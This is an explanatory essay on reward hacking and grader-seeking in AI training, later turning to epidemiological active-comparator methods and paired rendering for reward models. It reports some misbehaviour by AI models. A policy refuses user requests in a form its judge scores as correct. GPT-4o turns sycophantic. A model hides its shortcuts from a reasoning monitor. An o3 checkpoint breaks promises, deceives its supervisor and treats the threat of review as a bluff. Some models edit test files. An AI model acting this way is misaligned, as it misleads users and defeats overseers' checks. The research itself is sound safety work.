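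With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Anyone looking only at these scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing what users asked. When a user wanted at least 350 words about which habits to change to become successful, it refused and presented the refusal in a way the judge accepted as correct. It did something similar in all of the 100 or so outputs the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this behaviour, but the judge still gave it high scores.

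The same policy also did well with a judge that wasn't used in its training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, it scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 86.2% on them by related means. Policies trained from the other two chat models did worse on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

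A judge's agreement with the gold standard beforehand was a poor predictor of any of this. The table compares several of the training judges, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold-standard score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| The same, with grading criteria from the gold standard | 89.7 | Stays low or falls |
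| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Stays low or falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold standard almost equally well but produced opposite results. The researchers had measured agreement on answers from ordinary models, whereas a policy in training moves towards answers unlike any of those. The result of training therefore depends on how the judge treats these unusual answers. A judge that has copied the gold standard's reasoning has probably copied its blind spots too, in which case a policy that exploits the judge will also exploit the gold standard. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that the copied reasoning was essential.

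The experiment certainly contains a model of a judge, because the researchers trained the smaller judges to be one. The policy may have learned only a routine. It treated very different requests in much the same way, and its scores rose slowly for a long time and then jumped, as though it had found something that worked and repeated it. It could succeed with GPT-4.1 without a model of GPT-4.1 if that judge and the smaller ones share a weakness.

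The "gold standard" was itself a stronger judge, not an outcome. Anyone could have read the reply and seen whether the user got an essay about habits, but two AI judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

Users can also be the judges. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

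OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial had measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage. These reflected much the same judgment that the training had just optimised, so the trial provided little independent evidence.

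OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company describes no experiment that removed only the user ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the ratings may have done harm only in combination with the others.

A policy could learn to agree with whoever is talking without any detailed picture of its users. With memory, it could also use past conversations to work out what a particular user wants to hear, which would be closer to modelling its judge. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

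In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels when the user reads it, and bad advice can feel good for quite a while. Suppose a shopper asks an AI system for a laptop that can run a certain program, and it confidently recommends one that can't. The shopper might rate the answer highly at first but poorly a week later, after installing the program.

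*RLHS* (2025) tries to get the later rating without waiting a week. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulation of what would happen after the advice, then asks for their feedback. The researchers tested it on three tasks in which an AI system acted as a consultant, and in experiments with people. Compared with training on immediate feedback, the method significantly improved how well the advice served users, and satisfaction stayed high. They also found some evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another.

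This result suggests that much of the problem came from what evaluators didn't know when they gave their ratings. In Lang and colleagues' terms, hindsight lets the evaluator tell apart events that had looked the same. The result doesn't show how a policy trained on immediate feedback earns approval, because a general habit of sounding confident and a careful guess at what this customer would believe would both lose their reward once the facts came out.

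Hindsight feedback is still a judgment. The shopper who is happy with a laptop may never learn that one at half the price would have done the job. If a simulator made the consequences look better than they really are, the original error would return, this time in the simulator, and a policy could then be trained to exploit it. *RLHS* warns that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many stages. For code, a team can sometimes skip the simulation and wait to see whether the change causes a defect, but this is slow and provides no information about the changes they rejected.

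### When training reaches the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what the model did. If a model makes a test pass without solving the problem, the final code may look fine while the reasoning describes the shortcut. The reasoning is useful evidence about the outcome, but it becomes less useful if it also affects the model's reward.

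Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not used for any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, but solution features that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

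If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Language about shortcuts declined much faster, perhaps because the model mentioned each one more briefly. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown cheating falling by more than half, although it had probably risen by about a quarter.

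Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence, though from only one pair of runs, that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about shortcuts. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so other companies' models might react less strongly to the same pressure.

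The model didn't need to understand the grader to behave this way. If certain words lower the reward and the shortcut still earns reward, training will remove the words and keep the shortcut. The incentive is the same as in Lang and colleagues' example of the software installer that keeps error messages out of its log. But a model that did understand its grader might also stop using those words, and training would have removed the passages in which it explained why.

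## Testing whether a model follows the grader or the task

When a grader is always right, a model's behaviour doesn't reveal whether it is following the grader or doing the task. A coding model that aims at working code and one that aims at a high score write the same programs as long as only working code scores well. Their behaviour differs only when the grader changes or the model comes to believe it has.

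*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment to test whether a model follows the grader or the task. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, where a "belief" is information the model has absorbed and uses. A high score alone doesn't show reward-seeking. A model that has learned to skip every difficult test is cheating, but it may do so without representing a grader at all. The team explains in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a reward-seeker need not cheat.

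### Reading the reasoning, or asking in the prompt

The obvious test is to read what the model writes before it answers, and sometimes this works. Researchers asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy of the model saved partway through training) for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader in writing, then answered 4.

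*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased during o3's training, across alignment tests, capability tests and games. But a model can think about its grader and then ignore it, or follow its grader without mentioning it. On tests designed to tempt them, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Another language model classified the transcripts, not very reliably. The reasoning is also long and often changes direction, so it is hard to tell which thought led to the final action.

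Stating the preferences in the prompt seems to be a more direct test. Højmark and colleagues gave models short Python exercises with a note that, for example, the grader preferred double quotes and users preferred single ones. They swapped the two preferences and measured how far the model's choices moved. The o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader's preference wherever the note appeared. The early checkpoint leaned further than the late one when the note was in the system or developer instructions, but the results were mixed when it was in the user's message.

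GPT-5.5 was even less stable. With the note in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 points against one opponent and 40 against the other. Adding a line that named the task "subtle_bug" changed these figures to −9 and −5. The model sometimes treated the prompt as a possible test, in one case raising the possibility that "this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". A model that picks the other style because it predicts the real examiner will prefer it is still seeking approval, but this test would count it as favouring the grader's opponent. The problem probably grows with training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint.

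The case against prompting isn't conclusive. Højmark and colleagues distrust it partly because it failed to rank the late checkpoint above the early one, a ranking they expected on other grounds. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a different prompt test that did produce that ranking, using a task in which a hint about the reward contradicts the user's instruction. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released o3, regardless of how the researchers worded the instructions. It sometimes did so even after they told it that this would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In some of these cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

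The model ignored the number when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't following just any hint. Prompt tests can therefore detect reward-seeking, but they are much less reliable for measuring how strong it is, because the result depends heavily on wording and placement.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore moved the information about the grader out of the prompt and into training. They started with three choices that don't affect whether code works: building a list with a for-loop or a comprehension (a more compact expression), using single or double quotes, and catching errors or letting the program fail at once.

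Each experiment used two descriptions of a fictional world. In one, OpenAI's automated grader rewards comprehensions, and in the other, OpenAI's leadership insists on loops. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals. They described what the grader and the leadership reward but never how AI models behave, so that the model under test couldn't simply copy behavior it had read about.

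One copy of the model then trained on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in all. A second copy trained on the reverse, with a grader that rewards loops and leaders who insist on comprehensions. Finally, both copies did the same programming tasks, with prompts that mentioned neither preference. The result is the difference between them:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

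Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is then +50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap. If the documents only primed the model to use comprehensions, both copies would use more of them and the gap would stay near zero.

The test needs to give the grader and the user opposite preferences. In early trials, the researchers taught models the preference of only one authority at a time, and behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help its users might infer that they like whatever the grader likes. It can't make that inference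 if it has been taught that their preferences conflict.

When they average over several features, Højmark and colleagues measure the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of R / (1 − R), where R is the rate. Log-odds have no upper limit, whereas the rate of a feature that already appears 95% of the time can rise by only five percentage points, however strongly the model responds. The researchers also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count, because a rate of 0% or 100% would make the logarithm infinite.

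### What changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-only o3 training run, before any safety training. They set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law on code clarity. With six pairs, three features and two directions, they had to train 36 separate copies of each checkpoint.

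Each copy then went through 14 coding evaluations. Four were programming tasks, two of which involved a moral conflict. The other ten put the model in an awkward situation, such as one where it could falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor, but scored only the style of its code.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three opponents. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the probability of growth at 1.000 in each case. The three pairs without the grader serve as a negative control, a comparison in which the suspected effect should be absent. Their gaps changed comparatively little, although the estimated probability that the gap between users and EU law had grown was 0.98.

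The growth was also uneven across tasks. Of the 42 pairings of an evaluation with an opponent for the grader, 27 had a probability of growth above 0.95. On the coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and user more likely shrank than grew.

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The test was a coding task that the model could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get access rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke the promise.

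| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, also produced a small gap early and a large one late.

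The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The other copy stopped almost entirely once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. This would make sense if the original checkpoint already acted as though its grader rewarded finishing the task. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient to the model.

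In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, described its plan as deception, and carried it out. The researchers chose this example because it is so clear, but it shows that the model can recall both preferences and still follow the grader's.

### Models with known aims

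Nobody knows in advance what an o3 checkpoint is following, so the researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to have specific aims. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained one version to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model whom to please and kept the runs in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if the aim were its own, and trained it on the results.

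The method identified the right authority in 33 of 36 comparisons. All three failures involved the user-pleasing version, which slightly favored the grader on three of the four evaluations. The researchers attribute these failures to the model rather than the test, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new aim least well. Training had still moved it towards users on every evaluation. These aims came from a fairly small amount of training and may be shallow, so success here doesn't guarantee that the method would detect an aim that developed over a long training run.

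A better check came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The models were rewarded for passing tests on coding tasks and learned to edit the test files. For comprehensions on short Python exercises, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward-hack more readily than Kimi K2.5.

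The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files can't explain why these models became so responsive to a grader's preferences about loops. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating seems to have made the models attend to the grader more generally.

### Other explanations for the gap

The late o3 checkpoint mentions the fictional preferences in its reasoning more often than the early one does, so perhaps it remembers the documents better. To test this, Højmark and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model recalled at least one authority's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap still grew against all three opponents, with probabilities of at least 0.997. But on each of the ten added evaluations, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs, and on several it kept none.

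The filter also lets through runs in which the model recalled only one of the two preferences. When the checkpoints mentioned a preference from the documents, it was almost always the grader's. A model that recalls the grader's preference but not the leadership's isn't choosing between them. It may even infer that everyone shares the grader's preference, which the opposing party was supposed to prevent. This could inflate the coding-style results in particular. It is less of a concern for the broken promises, where at least some transcripts mention both sides.

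A related possibility is that a grader comes to mind more naturally during coding than a company's leadership does. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely tied to code, but they haven't done so. They have evidence against several other explanations. The gap grew among runs with similar amounts of reasoning, and also when they measured it in plain percentages. When they asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate how realistic the documents were, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for every authority, so the grader's documents hadn't become more believable than the rest.

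The probabilities of 1.000 are also less certain than they appear. They account for chance variation between runs of the same trained copy, but not for differences between rounds of document training, because the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model with an earlier recipe, the final rates stayed between 82% and 86%. This consistency is reassuring, although the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

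A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training a good deal before the method worked, so a model may show no gap because it isn't reward-seeking or because it didn't absorb the documents. A more capable model might also realise that its new beliefs are false and hide its reaction. The team scanned about 80,000 transcripts and found one in which a model wondered whether the implanted information was a red herring. One of the researchers still expects that fake documents may stop working on models with a more coherent picture of the world.

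### What this means for released models

These results don't show how strongly the released o3 seeks reward, because they come from checkpoints that had no safety training. In the odd-and-even task, the released model followed the reward hint less often than the late checkpoint. Safety training may have weakened the tendency, or it may have taught the model to recognise that kind of test. The discussion below *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* raises both possibilities without settling the matter.

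The two original open-weight models are also released products, and their gaps differ widely, at 33 and 2 points. Even that comparison is weak, because OpenAI didn't develop Kimi and there is no particular reason to expect Kimi's behavior to depend on what OpenAI's leadership wants. The o3 result comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The 87% does not measure how often any product lies to its users.

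Critics of the idea that reward-seeking is widespread point to everyday experience. Many people find the latest models helpful for discussing software design, where there is no score to pursue. These critics see most of the annoying behaviour left over from training as reflex. For example, a model keeps using a stock phrase after the user has explained why it doesn't work, even though repeating it is unlikely to please anyone. If the critics are right, models would flexibly pursue a score mainly in situations that look like graded exercises.

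Researchers who have studied metagaming reply that users see models cheat in ordinary coding work. But Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situation, not as a fixed trait. The disagreement is therefore over how often those situations arise in normal use. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, manual review confirmed metagaming reasoning in only about 0.01% of conversations, though a model can follow a grader without it.

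People also disagree about why a model would seek reward. It might pursue approval for its own sake, or because approval protects another goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. One commenter on the toy environment argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such blatant cheating because it invites correction. The reply was that the late checkpoint often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers wanted it to cheat. Nothing in its training so far had given it a reason to look well behaved. The contrastive method can't settle this, since both kinds of model would follow the grader while being graded.

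### Looking inside the network

The contrastive method measures what a model acts on, which may differ from what it represents internally. A model could represent that its code is broken and still give the report the grader would approve. Researchers look for such representations with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. A probe for truth has the same problem as the reporter in the vault story, because training it on labels from people may lead it to give the human simulator's answer instead of the true one.

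In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly in some contexts but to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Bob represents a mistaken supervisor, and his answers differ from the correct ones by design. The researchers then trained probes on cases where the model answered truthfully and applied them to cases where it gave Bob's answers.

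The probes often recovered the right answer anyway, especially from the middle layers. The best method closed 89% of the gap in ranking accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So a network can represent the truth and somebody's mistaken belief at the same time, and a simple probe can tell them apart. These conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had planted the errors themselves and had correct labels for every question. They also used a single name to trigger the errors, whereas a real reviewer's blind spots have no such marker.

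Most later probes were built to detect dishonesty rather than truth. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive statements, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still didn't consider it a robust defence, and Wen and colleagues' earlier detector had barely worked on the misleading models they studied.

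In 2026, Anthropic began looking inside its models for signs that they were aware of the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite its results for Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and the difference grew during training.

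Anthropic also suppressed the grader representation to see whether it affected behaviour, and the model's training reward fell. This is better evidence than a probe alone, since a probe may pick up information that the network never uses. But the changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage. A model can also be aware of a grader without obeying it, so these results don't show how far the model would go to satisfy one.

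Combining probes with contrastive beliefs might give a stricter test of whether a probe detects the truth, though this is only a suggestion by analogy with the experiments above. Researchers could use documents to teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which code its grader accepts, then apply a probe for "this code works" to both copies as they examine the same program. Whether the program works doesn't depend on what the grader accepts, so if the probe's readings differed between the copies, it would be picking up the grader's expected verdict.

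## Active comparators for reward models and review logs

Two copies of a model that differ only in their beliefs about the grader make a fair comparison. Epidemiologists can't copy patients, so they compare people who took one drug with people who took a different drug for the same complaint, rather than with people who took nothing. The second drug is the *active comparator*.

### How the design works

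A doctor who prescribes a drug was worried enough to treat the patient. The choice between two similar drugs tells us much less about how ill the patient was, since the patient needed treatment either way. If the patients on each drug were equally ill at the start, a later difference in their health must come from the drugs or from chance, even if the records don't show how ill anyone was.

Suppose drug A multiplies the rate of heart attacks by a, and drug B multiplies it by b. Patients who need either drug already have k times the rate of untreated people. Then

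A compared with no treatment = a × k

B compared with no treatment = b × k

A compared with B = (a × k) / (b × k) = a / b

The unknown k cancels. If drug B has no effect on heart attacks, b is 1, so the result is the effect of drug A.

The two groups also need a common starting point. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) describes the *active-comparator, new-user design*, which includes only people who are starting one of the two drugs. They must have taken neither drug during a washout period, such as the previous 12 months. Researchers measure each patient's health before the first prescription and follow both groups from the day of that prescription, called time zero.

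Baumeister and colleagues used the design to study whether thiazides, a common treatment for high blood pressure, cause tooth decay. They compared people starting a thiazide with people starting another blood-pressure drug, and excluded anyone who had taken such a drug in the previous 180 days.

The washout matters because long-term users have already tolerated the drug. Those it harmed early may have stopped taking it or died. Observational studies of hormone replacement therapy once suggested that it protected women's hearts, but a large randomised trial found more cardiovascular events among women who started it than among those given a placebo. Baumeister and colleagues note that observational studies of new users also contradicted the protective effect.

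A shared time zero also prevents what epidemiologists call immortal time bias. A study might count people as treated from its first day because they filled a prescription three months later. They had to survive those three months to fill it, so the study credits the drug with survival that came before treatment.

### A comparator that changed the result

Proton pump inhibitors (PPIs) reduce stomach acid, and some studies had linked them to heart attacks. *Proton pump inhibitors and myocardial infarction* (Chui, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) examined the link in Hong Kong's public health records. It compared each patient's risk at different times, which removes the influence of anything fixed about the person. In the two weeks after patients started a PPI, the rate of first heart attacks was 2.30 times their usual rate.

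The researchers then repeated the analysis with H2 blockers, another class of drugs for the same stomach complaints. There is no good evidence that H2 blockers cause heart attacks, but the rate after starting one was 2.46 times the usual rate. Dividing the PPI ratio of 2.30 by 2.46 gives 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.35, so the apparent danger of PPIs was no longer present when they were compared with H2 blockers.

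The likely explanation is that the early symptoms of a heart attack can feel like indigestion. A doctor prescribes a stomach drug, and the heart attack enters the record days later. This is *protopathic bias*, which is closely related to confounding by indication and occurs when the outcome has already begun before treatment starts. *Proton Pump Inhibitors and the Risk of Adverse Cardiac Events* (Juurlink, Dormuth and colleagues, 2013) had found a similar pattern in Ontario, where the odds ratio for a heart attack soon after starting treatment was 1.8 for both classes of drug.

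H2 blockers were an imperfect comparator in the Hong Kong study. Heart attacks were only about a fifth as common as usual in the two weeks before an H2 blocker prescription, but about as common as usual before a PPI prescription. Doctors may have avoided giving H2 blockers to patients who had just had a heart attack. PPI users also had more coexisting illnesses. Still, the result agrees with a large randomised trial in which PPIs did not increase cardiovascular events over three years.

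Unlike Chui and colleagues, Degen and Schöttker (2025) used a new-user cohort in *Associations of potentially inappropriate medications in older adults with mortality and hospitalizations*. They studied drugs on an expert list of medicines that older people are advised to avoid, using data on people aged 60 and over from UK Biobank, a large health study. They analysed the data in three ways, each time adjusting for dozens of recorded health and social factors.

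| Comparison | Hazard ratio for death within a year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users and non-users of discouraged drugs | 1.01 | 0.83 to 1.24 |
| New users of discouraged and recommended drugs, for any condition | 1.57 | 1.24 to 2.00 |
| New users of discouraged and recommended drugs, matched by condition | 1.23 | 0.80 to 1.89 |

The second comparison mixes people with very different illnesses, while the third compares people who needed treatment for the same one. Matching by condition removed more than half of the apparent extra risk. But only 132 people died in the matched analysis, and its confidence interval includes 1.57, so chance could account for the change. The researchers also had to leave out six conditions, including dementia, because they couldn't match patients for them. The discouraged drugs for dementia include some of the more worrying ones, so part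 of the drop may come from studying a safer set of drugs.

### Two responses to the same worry

In the example of 1,000 code changes, extra testing halved the defect rate but seemed to double it, because the reviewer ordered tests mostly for risky changes. Suppose the test servers break down for a while. The reviewer flags another 240 changes for the same reasons as before, again 160 risky and 80 ordinary, but can only ask the programmers for longer written descriptions, which don't prevent defects.

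| Reviewer's response | Defects in 160 risky changes | Defects in 80 ordinary changes | Total defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | 32 | 2 | 34 (14.2%) |
| Longer description | 64 | 4 | 68 (28.3%) |

The analyst can now see from the totals alone that testing halves defects. The analyst doesn't need to know which changes were risky, only that the reviewer was equally worried about both groups. The changes given longer descriptions supply the missing potential outcome, because their defect rate of 28.3% is the rate the tested changes would have had without testing. Comparing them with unflagged changes, which had a defect rate of 6.8%, would make the useless descriptions seem to quadruple defects.

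The same approach could work on real review logs, although the details below are untested and drawn by analogy from drug studies. An analyst would compare flagged cases that got different responses, not flagged cases with unflagged ones. Time zero would be the moment of the flag, and the analyst would match cases using only what the log contained by then. A washout could exclude files that had extra testing in the 90 days before the flag, because those tests may already have removed the worst bugs.

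Each change should stay in the group the reviewer chose for it, even if the tests never ran. Suppose changes go live immediately but tests start five days later. If a change that fails on the second day counts as untested, every tested change has already survived five days, which makes testing look more effective than it is. The team also has to count defects the same way for both groups, which means leaving out bugs found during testing.

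Suppose the active comparator for testing is a second reviewer who prevents a quarter of all defects, leaving 51 instead of 68. Testing then leads to a third fewer defects than a second review. This comparison helps a team choose between the two, but it doesn't measure the effect of testing compared with doing nothing, or show whether testing would help the changes nobody flagged.

A protective comparator can make the other treatment look harmful. *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* (Schultze, Brown and colleagues, 2024) examined fractures among people taking thiazolidinediones, a class of diabetes drugs. The fracture rate while people were taking them was 1.50 times the usual rate. With sulfonylureas, another class of diabetes drugs, as the comparator, the ratio rose to 2.14 because the fracture rate on sulfonylureas was 0.70 times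 the usual rate, although that figure could be due to chance. Schultze and colleagues recommend reporting each drug's result separately so that readers can see which one is responsible for the difference.

If both treatments do the same harm, the comparison hides it. *Performance of the Self-Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* (2025) tested the method as a way to screen drugs for side effects. Active comparators reduced false alarms but made the screening much less sensitive. In one database, each of two comparison antibiotics was itself associated with higher rates of 73% of the outcomes. Similarly, if testing and second reviews both delay urgent security fixes, comparing them won't reveal the harm the delay causes.

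Cases with the same recorded reason can also differ in severity. Her and colleagues warn that doctors may give a new drug to sicker or healthier patients than the older alternative. The data may not show this difference because, as Langan and colleagues point out, a doctor's expectation about a patient forms in the doctor's mind.

In the code example, suppose the servers never broke down and the reviewer asked for longer descriptions when the worry was mild. If the comparison group had 80 risky changes and 160 ordinary ones, it would have 40 defects, and testing would seem to prevent only 15% of them. With 40 risky changes and 200 ordinary ones, it would have 26 defects, and testing would again look harmful. Langan and colleagues suggest using more than one comparison group and checking whether the estimate changes. In a review log, a large difference between the estimates could mean that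 the reviewer sorted cases by risk, or that one of the comparison responses itself affects the outcome.

### One answer in two styles

A reward model scores answers, so the closest equivalent of a shared reason for treatment is shared content. Two answers that contain the same facts but differ in style should get the same score, unless the style makes one better.

When each answer exists in only one style, comparisons can't separate quality from a bonus for style. Xu and colleagues solve this problem with *paired rendering*. They write each answer in both a terse and an elaborate form, assume that the two forms are equally good, and have a judge compare them. Quality then cancels out, so the comparison measures only the style bonus.

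In the earlier example, elaborate answer B scored one point higher than terse answer A, and the judge's bonus for elaboration could have been zero, one or three points. To find out which, the developer can write an elaborate version of A and have the judge compare it with the terse one. The judge would choose the elaborate version 50% of the time with no bonus, 73% with a one-point bonus, and 95% with a three-point bonus.

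Real judges may also prefer whichever answer comes first. If c is the bonus for elaboration and k is the bonus for coming first, the chance that the judge chooses the elaborate version is

sigmoid(c + k) when it comes first

sigmoid(c − k) when it comes second

Suppose these chances are 88% and 73%. The corresponding scores are 2 and 1, so c is 1.5 and k is 0.5.

Xu and colleagues tested paired rendering on four AI judges, writing each answer about the Moon with and without the empty clauses. They analysed the same verdicts twice, once giving each version its own quality (the unpaired analysis) and once giving both versions of an answer the same quality (the paired analysis).

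To measure how much the verdicts revealed about the bonus, they again tried a range of values for it and compared how probable each one made the verdicts. They expressed the difference between the best and worst values in *nats*, the units of the natural logarithm. A difference of one nat means the best value makes the verdicts about 2.72 times as probable as the worst one does, and zero nats means all the values make the verdicts equally probable.

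| Answers written in two styles | Unpaired analysis | Paired analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

Even 10.8 nats is strong evidence, since the best value is then about 49,000 times as good an explanation as the worst. The 172.7 nats correspond to a ratio of about 10^75. This means that thousands of verdicts together rule out a bonus very different from the estimate, but it doesn't show that the judges were extremely biased.

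Because both analyses used the same verdicts, all of the extra information comes from the assumption that the two versions are equally good. That assumption is reasonable for empty clauses about the Moon. But elaboration might improve an answer to a confused student, and the method would count that improvement as bias.

The statistical prior still affects the estimated bonus. With 40 answers in two styles, a weak prior on quality moved the estimate by an average of 0.09 points from the value that best fitted the verdicts, and a strong prior moved it by 0.66. Developers can now reduce this effect by weakening the prior, which they could not do in the unpaired analysis because it had no best-fitting value.

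Code may be well suited to this design. A program can remove comments or change the layout of code without altering what it does, and running the same tests on both versions can check that they behave the same way. A team could send the two versions to randomly chosen reviewers, with nobody seeing both, and compare the approval rates. This would directly measure how much reviewers favor tidy code. This suggestion is based on Xu and colleagues' work with AI judges, and a test with human reviewers would need many more pairs because their judgments vary more from day to day.

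### Training on rewritten answers

Developers can also use rewritten answers to train a reward model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They first measured how much four reward models favoured each feature. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write pairs of answers to 100 questions, with the answers in each pair differing mainly in that feature, and asked three people to judge each pair.

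Rewriting can leave its own marks on an answer, such as smoother grammar. The researchers therefore had the model add the feature to the original answer, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites with each other instead of using the original. This works like an active comparator, because both answers have been rewritten.

On average across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs. The researchers call this *miscalibration*. They also measured *skew*, the share of pairs in which a model preferred the version with the added feature. The models' skew differed from the human judges' by an average of 20.5 percentage points.

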